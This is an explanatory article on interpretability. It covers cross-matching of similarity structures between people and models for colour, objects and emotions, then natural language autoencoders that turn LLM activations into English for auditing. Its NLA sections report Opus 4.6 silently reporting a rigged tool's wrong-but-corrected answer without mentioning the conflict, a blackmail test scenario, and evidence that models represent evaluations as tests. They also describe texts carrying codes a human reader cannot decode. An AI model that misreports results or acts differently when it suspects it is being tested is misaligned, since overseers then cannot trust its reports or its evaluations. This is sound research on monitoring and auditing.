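The sum can have several low points. Suppose red and orange are 1 apart, orange and green 3, and red and green 4. The second table has the same distances for three unlabelled colours, where X is red, Y is orange and Z is green. The correct assignment gives a sum of 0. The reversed one, which links red to Z and green to X, gives about 1.8. Halfway between the two, with red and green each split evenly between X and Z, the sum is about 4.4. Any small change to the reversed assignment increases the sum, so a search that starts nearby and only accepts changes that lower the sum will end there.

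The researchers therefore ran the search from many random starts, 200 for each pair of human groups and 500 for each comparison with a model. To make the search easier, they subtracted εH(Γ) from the sum. H(Γ) is the entropy of Γ, which is high when the weights are spread out, and ε sets how much the entropy counts. They then kept the assignment whose sum was lowest without this term.

Even 500 starts can miss the true minimum. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026) proves that computing it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov-Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) points out a flaw in an argument often made in earlier papers, that the problem must be hard because it is a special case of the quadratic assignment problem. The argument fails because a hard problem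 can have easy special cases.

The researchers restore the labels only after the assignment is final. For each colour, they then check whether its largest weight goes to the same colour in the other table. The matching rate is the share of colours that pass, which would be about 1.1 per cent by chance.

### Which tables matched

The table gives the results for people, in per cent, averaged over 20 random draws of groups. In the last two columns, a colour counts as correct if its counterpart has one of the three or five largest weights.

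| Groups compared | Largest weight | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51 | 83 | 94 |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57 | 87 | 95 |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Chance | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Matching worked within each kind of colour vision but failed between them. A poor search is unlikely to explain the failure. In the example that Kawakita and colleagues plotted, the assignments with the lowest sums were wrong, and over all 20 draws the lowest sum was consistently higher between the two kinds of vision than within either. Reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind groups' space but far apart in the other groups' space. The rest of the layout is similar, and the two tables in the plotted example had a correlation of 0.66.

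The comparison with models included two simple formulas as controls. RGB measures the distance between two colours' red, green and blue values. LAB applies a colour-difference formula in a standard colour space. All figures below are for comparisons with the 426 people who had typical colour vision.

| Compared with people | Correlation | Matching rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4 |
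| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4 |

RGB is an important control because a hex code lists red, green and blue values, so a model could calculate distances from the codes without any information about how colours look. The low matching rate for RGB is evidence that GPT-4 did more than this. GPT-3.5 usually linked a colour to the right one or a similar one. GPT-4's table matched that of the colour-blind participants at a rate of only 1.1 per cent. A version of GPT-4 that can process images rated patches of colour instead of codes, and its ratings matched people's slightly less well.

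LAB's colour similarities correlate with people's almost as closely as GPT-4's do, yet almost none of its colours matched theirs. The correlation is calculated with the colours already paired by label, so it doesn't show whether a different pairing would fit better. In simulations by Kawakita and colleagues, pairs of similarity tables with correlations of about 0.7 had matching rates that ranged from chance to nearly perfect.

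The human ratings were much less noisy in the comparison with GPT-4, which gave 91.4 per cent, than in the comparison between two groups of people, which gave 51 per cent. The GPT-4 comparison averaged the ratings of all 426 people, with up to about sixteen people per pair of colours, while each group of 128 supplied 9,600 ratings, or about two per pair. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 resembles people more than they resemble each other.

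### The inverted spectrum

In 1690 John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one person's mind the experience that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both people would call the violet blue, because they had learned the word from the same flowers. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference.

Palmer's *Consciousness and Isomorphism* shows that whether similarity ratings can reveal which colours a person experiences depends on whether colour space is symmetric. Suppose colour space is a circle, as in Isaac Newton's diagram, and one person's experiences are a mirror image of everyone else's. This person experiences purple, blue and a yellowish green where others experience red, orange and green. Others rate red as closer to orange than to green. The inverted person gives the same rating, because purple is closer to blue than to yellowish green. Every other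 rating also stays the same, just as turning or flipping a ring of evenly spaced months leaves the distances between them unchanged.

Real colour space has three dimensions (hue, saturation and lightness) and a lopsided shape. A vivid yellow is much lighter than a vivid blue, so someone with those two experiences swapped would judge blue things to be lighter than yellow ones. Palmer finds three swaps that might still escape detection:

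- red with green
- blue with yellow, together with black with white
- all three pairs at once

Even these symmetries are only approximate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* notes that people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, so swapping red with green would change some distances between colours. Yellow turns brown when darkened, which looks like a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* concludes that such asymmetries seem to rule out every undetectable swap of hues.

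Palmer is less certain, because people with red and green swapped may exist. One gene gives the eye's long-wavelength cones the pigment of the medium-wavelength cones, and another does the reverse. Either gene alone causes red–green colour blindness. A person with both would have the two pigments exchanged and could still tell red from green. Nobody has found such a person. Palmer takes this as a sign that, if such people exist, the swap would be hard or impossible to detect from their behaviour.

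In the GPT-4 comparison, the assignments with the lowest sums tended to have high matching rates, so the search found no mirror image that fitted equally well. The asymmetry of colour space can explain this, but so could the choice of colours. If colour space were perfectly circular but researchers happened to pick more reds than greens, the sample could fit onto itself in only one way, and the matching would succeed. A person with mirrored experiences would still give exactly the same ratings as everyone else, and the procedure would match their red to everyone else's red. A unique match therefore does not rule out Locke's case.

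### Shared structure and shared experience

Palmer argues that behaviour can reveal how a person's experiences relate to one another, but not what the experiences are like. Someone with no colour experience could in principle give the same ratings. Kawakita and colleagues likewise treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They use language models to illustrate this, and do not claim that a model whose ratings match people's is conscious. The philosopher Keith Allen makes the same point about language models in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*.

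Philosophers disagree about whether the structure of a colour space could ever settle which colour is which. Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block argue that the asymmetry of human colour space is irrelevant, because some possible creature could have a symmetric one. For instance, a creature that sees only shades of grey could have black and white swapped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that every possible space of such qualities must be asymmetric, which would rule out these cases too.

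A failed match is also hard to interpret. Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that people whose tables don't match must have different experiences, but they acknowledge that similarity ratings may partly reflect knowledge of concepts. They also matched only groups, and Oizumi says in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the study therefore can't show how individuals differ.

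The main limitation for interpretability is that GPT-4's table contains its answers, not its activations. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's embeddings and leave open whether it represents colour internally as people do. Two systems can produce the same table by different mechanisms, and the table does not show which activation pattern stands for red. The researchers also suggest that a shared language and culture may have contributed to the match, since the participants spoke English and GPT-4 probably learned mostly from English text.

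People and models can also differ in other judgements about colour. *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue* (Savchuk, 2025) describes an experiment in which people and a text-only language model answered questions such as what colour anger is. Douglas Guilbeault, who worked on the study, reports in AIhub's *Statistical or embodied* (2026) that the model's answers differed in several ways from colour-blind people's. He had expected this if people use more than the statistics of language.

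### Objects and emotions

*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to pictures of 1,854 objects. The human similarity table came from 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The researchers compared it with activations from the last layers of 27 vision networks, so this test does concern the models' internals.

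The best network, a version of CLIP, matched 26.2 per cent of the objects correctly, and when it was wrong it tended to choose a similar object. Some networks trained to name objects reached about 10 per cent. Networks trained on images alone stayed at chance, although several had about the same correlation with the human table as the networks trained on names (around 0.4). Further training on object names raised some of these image-only networks to about 10 per cent, which suggests that the names caused the improvement.

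Takahashi and colleagues also looked through each network's 500 runs for the one with the highest matching rate. For most networks trained with names or captions, that rate was about 10 per cent, even though the run with the lowest sum was often at chance. In those cases, the runs included a better assignment, but it had a higher sum.

Emotions have given weaker matches. Japan's National Institute for Basic Biology (NIBB, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 arranged emotion words by similarity, three at a time. A structure related to arousal, or how activated a person feels, was clearer with 99 words than with six. The researchers caution that they studied the meanings of words, not the emotions people feel.

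*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) came closer to felt emotion by using people's reports of how 550 short videos made them feel. Google's Gemini estimated the same reactions from the videos. The researchers also sorted the videos into ten categories by the emotions people reported, and checked how often a video was at least matched to one in the right category.

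| | Two groups of people | People and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between tables | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Same video (per cent) | 16.4 | 2.4 |
| Same category (per cent) | 66.2 | 50.5 |

With shuffled ratings, about 1 per cent of videos and 18 per cent of categories matched. Gemini's table therefore supports translating between broad kinds of emotion, but barely supports translating between individual videos. Gemini did worst on videos whose meaning depends on context. In one, a man kisses a pregnant woman's neck and then repeatedly shoves her against a wall. People reported negative emotions, while Gemini gave high ratings for "romantic" and "sexy".

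## Natural language autoencoders: turning activations into English and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes free English text about a single activation, whereas the colour experiments compared a model's answers with people's and the object experiments could match activations only to a fixed list of pictures. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns the activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and applied it to several of the company's Claude models. Slava Chalnev independently built a closely related system for Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026).

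No dataset pairs activations with correct English descriptions, so researchers cannot grade the generated texts directly. The round trip instead compares the original activation with the one rebuilt from the text, which is the same idea as the cycle loss in vec2vec.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The target model, whose activations the researchers want to read, stays unchanged. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers replace one token's vector in the prompt with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes the description one token at a time, as it would any other reply.

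The reconstructor is a second copy of the model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the text inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map with a constant shift then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. In most of the Claude experiments, the original activations came from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so the text only has to convey its direction.

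Write h for an activation, z for the text about it and R(z) for the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts both models to lower the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and the texts that the verbalizer writes for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignores the text and always returns h̄ scores 0, so the part that all activations share, which inflated the cosine similarities for vec2vec, doesn't help here. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

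The reconstructor learns from this loss by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as the reward, because it affects the loss only through the words it picks, and gradients cannot pass through a discrete choice of words.

For the open models, the researchers used GRPO, in which the verbalizer writes several texts about the same activation and training compares their rewards. Suppose three texts lead to squared errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, so their rewards are −0.10, −0.20 and −0.30. The average reward is −0.20, so training makes the first text more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor's regression step uses the same batch of texts, and each model's update treats the other model as fixed.

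### Why the text stays in English

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. A code that no person can read would reduce the loss just as well. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each snippet and summarises what a language model would probably be representing at that point to predict what comes next. One snippet about Korean history broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon", and the summary described a formal historical chronicle in which the dynasty's name needed completing. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The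 warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The summaries work like the seed dictionary in word translation, but they are less reliable guides. A dictionary pair is a known translation, whereas Claude has to guess what the activation contains from the snippet alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA can reach nearly the same FVE after a warm start on deliberately false guesses.

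The second safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the style of the warm start. For each token, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all possible next tokens w of

p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

where q(w) is the probability that the verbalizer gave to w right after the warm start and p(w) is the probability it gives now. Raising a nonsense token from 0.001 to 0.5 adds about 3.1 to the sum, while raising an ordinary word from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only about 0.1. Garble is therefore expensive. A fluent falsehood can be cheap, since the name of the wrong king may have been nearly as likely as the name of the right one.

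The style of the summaries persists through the later training. *Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026) describes explanations from a released NLA for Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. Almost all had the same three parts: the type of document, a quotation from the context with a comment, and a description of the final token. The prompt for the summaries asked for a similar format. Removing the last part worsened the reconstruction far more than removing the other two together, so much of this NLA's score comes from describing a single token.

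Readable text can still carry a hidden code, for example in the order of its passages or the choice between synonyms. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the form of the texts without changing their meaning and measured the FVE again. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims, or compressing the text to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE much more, which the researchers expected because these changes also remove information.

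These results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or word order, but weaker evidence against a code made of false statements. If the verbalizer consistently named one dynasty when the activation concerned another, the French translation would preserve the error and the reconstructor could still use it.

Another shortcut would be to copy the input into the text. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model, so it could then compute much the same activation again. The texts sometimes quote the input, but they can't copy all of it because they are limited to under 500 tokens and the researchers trained on activations from longer contexts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough further training, the system could come to rely mainly on either shortcut.

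### Editing a text to change behaviour

The reconstructor turns any text into an activation, so researchers can edit a description and test the resulting activation on the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit". Earlier work found that Haiku 3.5 already represents possible rhymes at the end of the first line, and the NLA descriptions for Opus 4.6 also mentioned a rabbit at that point.

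The researchers took the text for the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

They then replaced the target model's activation at the line break with

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. Using the difference means that errors common to both reconstructions cancel out.

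When the edit was applied strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained on the layer where the earlier work had located the planning.

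A vector made from a text full of mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, a problem the next experiment avoids. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA texts for the token at the end of the formula to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. They averaged the resulting vector differences over five texts and added the average at that token. This made odd answers more common, and a random vector had less effect. The edit did not mention the number the model should give, so it must have changed something that the choice depends on.

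However, small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus 4.6 gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour using the public version of the model.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA texts referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

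They then examined five conversations, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the NLA texts mentioned the new language well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

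The faulty examples strongly support the NLA texts because they exist whether or not anyone trusts the translation. The tripod tablet was independent evidence in the same way. The texts showed which language the model was representing and how early. They did not mention training data, so the researchers had to work out the likely cause themselves.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and reused it. An attribution graph, which estimates how strongly internal features influence an output, supported this. The texts also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded only that the model had registered the discrepancy,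 not that it had planned to deceive.

### Suspected evaluation awareness

Anthropic tests its models in invented situations before release. The results may be misleading if a model represents the situation as a test and therefore behaves differently. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the transcript the researchers examined, the model did not do so, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test. An NLA text for the same transcript included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

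Nobody can directly check whether the model represented the situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make this more or less likely and looked at whether the NLA texts changed accordingly. Writing about 500 tokens for every activation takes a lot of compute, so they chose 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses. A transcript counted as showing evaluation awareness if a language model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 texts. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the language model on 97 per cent.

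The researchers first compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent for the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations. The measure also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, both about designing tests.

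The second manipulation changed the activations directly. The researchers took the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those for a matched prompt without that statement. On all six tests they tried, adding this difference raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.

For the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on every test, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

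The direction of these changes is more informative than the percentages. If each text had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being a false alarm, about 22 per cent of transcripts (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) would count as aware. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are much rarer there, but they could be more common in texts about exam questions. The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, partly because a sample of 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

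### How many of the claims are true?

Claims about the input are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages, and Haiku 4.5 split the resulting texts into claims and compared them with the passages. The table gives the rates reported in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, with examples from the passage on Korean history.

| Kind of claim | Example | True (per cent) |
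|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of the Joseon dynasty | 64 |
| Entity | It mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28 |
| Detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24 |

Most of the false claims are related to the passage. One NLA text named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source on Korean history that the passage did not mention. Chalnev saw the same pattern in his system. When Alice gave apples to Bob in a word problem, the description kept the structure of the event but changed Alice to Sarah and the apples to marbles.

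The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims in the text for the last token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the texts for earlier tokens. They therefore read NLA texts for recurring themes and give individual details little weight. But the ten texts are not independent evidence, because the same verbalizer writes all of them and neighbouring activations have much in common, so a mistake that the verbalizer makes consistently would also recur.

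The reconstructor might also help to separate true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. On average, the error increased more after deleting a true claim than a false one, and more after deleting a false but related claim than an unrelated one. Both differences were too noisy to use for judging a single claim.

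If true claims help the reconstruction more than false ones, training should reduce the share of false claims. That share stayed roughly flat during the training of Anthropic's NLAs. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on three open models and found that it rose, as they report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding accuracy directly. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B as usual, then added 50 steps in which a language model judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. Accuracy improved substantially, but the NLAs became less sensitive to concepts that they had inserted into the activations. Using the same reward throughout training made the texts vague. The method also works only for claims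 that the judge can check against the input, but an auditor usually wants to know about the model's processing.

The verbalizer may introduce some false claims itself. It is a full language model, so it can infer a situation from the activation and add details that usually accompany it. Chalnev points out that if the activation comes from the middle of a calculation, the verbalizer might solve the problem itself, and a reader could not tell whether the target model had reached the answer yet.

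Texts can also leave out information that the activation contains. In Chalnev's test on multiplication and similar problems with two-digit answers, a simple linear classifier identified the answer's first digit from the activation every time, but the description included that digit only 52 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may represent some things it cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. If an NLA text doesn't mention a suspicion or a plan, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

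### Identifying a state and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that even a perfect reconstruction would show only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. They imagine a text whose first part lists words that occur with the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second part describes the state as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

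A description can also be true without explaining how the model reached its answer. In one experiment, researchers asked Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature for Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model arrived at Texas. The two phrases would still get the same score if the reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas from each.

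This problem is less serious if a state's position in activation space is closely tied to its role. If an activation that leads the model to soften bad news differs from one that merely reflects apologetic words, then a correct statement about the decision to soften the news should help the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept that such statements can affect the score, but object that the score rewards them for moving the vector closer to its target, not for being true. The deletion experiment doesn't settle this because it covered only claims about the input.

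Šekrst and Geld also read the steering results more cautiously than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who took the reward experiment as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about its situation. They reply that the edited vector may act like an added instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment would then show that the state affects the model's choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers. This weaker reading is plausible because the vector was inserted at the end of the formula, where we would expect the model to represent the formula's content.

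Likewise, a state that represents artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could explain why the evaluation-awareness measure differs between tests and real use, and why it falls with more realistic prompts. It explains the steering result less well, because the steering vectors came from matched prompts that differed in whether they mentioned testing. Even so, steering with them doesn't show that the model is in the same state during an ordinary test.

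Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present NLAs as a source of hypotheses to check with other methods, and they checked them this way in their case studies. They do not treat the reconstruction score as proof. Šekrst and Geld think this is good advice for ordinary behaviour but hard to follow where auditors most need it, because nobody has a record of the right answer to compare with the text unless experimenters planted a hidden goal in the model. They also worry that readers will take the texts as testimony, especially since Anthropic's announcement described the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text.

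They propose that researchers report statements that identify a state separately from statements about what it does, and publish the error rate for claims that can be checked. A statement about a state's role should pass a test like the one with the rabbit and the mouse before researchers use it in an audit. In this test, a researcher edits only that statement and rebuilds the activation. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the score does not support the statement. If it changes, the researcher can add the difference to the target model's activation and check whether the model's behavior matches the edited statement.

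## Why a good reconstruction score does not show that the text is true

Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can contain enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves a related result, that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that someone who reads the texts as plain English will learn the truth from them.

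### Relabelling every text

Write V for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor, so that V(h) is the text about an activation h. Let σ be any one-to-one rule that exchanges texts for other texts. Now build a second NLA from the first. Its verbalizer writes σ(V(h)) instead of V(h), and its reconstructor undoes the exchange before working as usual. The round trip is

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

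where ∘ means that the step on the right comes first. The exchange and its reversal cancel, so the second NLA rebuilds every activation exactly as the first one does. The FVE is therefore the same, and so is any other score that depends only on the original and rebuilt activations.

Suppose an NLA writes only three texts, all of them true, and σ exchanges the first two.

| Activation | First NLA | Second NLA | Squared error of both |
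|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | The prompt is a test. | The prompt is a real request. | 0.10 |
| h₂ | The prompt is a real request. | The prompt is a test. | 0.20 |
| h₃ | The prompt is a recipe. | The prompt is a recipe. | 0.15 |

For h₁, the second verbalizer writes that the prompt is a real request. The second reconstructor turns this back into "The prompt is a test" and rebuilds the activation with the usual error of 0.10. Both NLAs have the same average error, 0.15, and so the same FVE. But a person who believes the texts is right about all three activations with the first NLA and only one with the second.

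The exchange is a symmetry, like those of the four seasons, because it changes nothing that the score measures. Denamganaï also proves that a reader of the second NLA's texts does exactly as well as someone who reads the first NLA's texts but misunderstands them according to σ. What people can learn from an NLA therefore depends on whether its words mean what they take them to mean, which the reconstruction score does not measure. In practice, the link to English comes from the warm start and the penalty for drifting away from it.

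Denamganaï acknowledges that the proof compares an NLA only with relabelled copies of itself, so higher scores could still go with truer texts among the NLAs that training actually produces. Few of the possible relabellings are likely to arise in training, since a network would have to learn both an arbitrary exchange of texts and its exact reversal. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a high score is evidence of a true text in practice.

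### Score and usefulness during training

Bazzani and Mossing ran several tests of usefulness while they trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B. During the first 100 of 500 training steps, results on every test improved along with reconstruction. After that, reconstruction and some test results kept improving, but the texts got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model might have solved a maths problem. The researchers suggest that longer training replaces details that matter little for reconstruction with others that matter more, even if an auditor would have preferred the original details.

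Quoting the input can also raise the score. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer the activations from twelve consecutive positions instead of one, its texts copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. They then trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the input instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. The copying did little harm on their tests, but the reconstructor's result shows that a text can score fairly high without interpreting the activations.

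### Starting from false guesses

In the summer of 2026, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One run had the usual warm start on Claude's guesses about snippets of text. They deliberately started the other run on statements Claude had written that were related to its guesses but false. For example, one snippet advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote that the art came from Portuguese fishing villages.

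Once the NLAs were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 split their texts about 1,000 new passages into claims and judged whether each claim was true of its passage. Zhang and Turner call the claims that pass this check plausible rather than true, because a claim can fit the passage without correctly describing the model's computation.

| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
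| FVE after further training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start (per cent) | 21 | 0.08 |
| Plausible claims after further training (per cent) | 7.6 | 0.7 |

Training for reconstruction almost closed the gap in FVE but left a tenfold gap in plausibility. Within the normal run, FVE rose while the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

Training did remove some kinds of bad text. In one test, Zhang and Turner ended each of Claude's guesses with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," a sentence adapted from the Roman senator Cato. After the warm start, the verbalizer added this sentence to every text. It stopped within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12 per cent of the run.

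In a second test, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9 per cent of texts still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6 per cent did. At the end there were two mentions in 1,000 texts, one of them a reference to Carthage College, and neither was admiring.

Zhang and Turner attribute this to the limit of 150 tokens per text. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, and a metaphor takes more words than a plain description. Training therefore removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, but a false detail that varies with the input does help, so it can remain.

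Zhang and Turner propose two explanations for why the NLA that started from false guesses scored high. The first is that a few true fragments are enough for good reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, and earlier work had found that the part of an NLA text about the final token matters most for reconstruction. When they kept only that part of Claude's normal guesses in a side experiment, the resulting NLA still reached an FVE of 0.67. The second explanation is that the false claims vary with the input in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. The side experiment supports the first explanation but does not exclude the second.

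The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's standard configuration. Even the normal NLA made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6, so larger systems may be less affected by a bad start. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, so the higher score again did not go with the truer texts. However, scores for different models are hard to compare because their activations differ.

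### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026) tested which claims affect the score in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims and replaced each with a different one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from each version. Dingeto measured the similarity to the original activation on a scale where 0 is the level for unrelated activations and 1 is perfect.

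The unedited texts scored 0.84. Only 2.1 per cent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing the whole text lowered the score to 0.75, while replacing its content words with filler lowered it to 0.04. This NLA's score therefore depends on the text's general subject and very little on most of its particular claims.

Dingeto calls the 2 per cent a lower bound because the method also misses claims that matter. In a control test, the method found a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. The 2 per cent figure also depends on careful editing. When another language model did the editing, it rewrote more than the chosen claim in almost a third of cases, which made about seven times as many claims seem to matter.

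The false details probably arise in part because the activation contains little specific information. Linear classifiers were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed texts has to fill in the missing details.

Dingeto also built a setting that makes Zhang and Turner's second explanation easy to test. Small language models learned to write stories from a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. An NLA then described an activation taken after the name, place and object had appeared in the story, but before the activity and ending. The table shows one case, in which the NLA's text scored 0.94.

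| Blank | In the story | In the NLA's text | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly on the true one. The story had not yet mentioned the activity, so the activation cannot contain it, and "paint" must be carrying some other information. Such codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary training.

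Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on this verbalizer's texts. Changing a true claim still lowered the score, but changing a code word rarely did. The share of claims in the coded blanks that affected the score fell from between 53 and 89 per cent to between 8 and 23 per cent. The false words therefore encoded information that only the original reconstructor had learned to decode, much like the relabelled texts in the proof.

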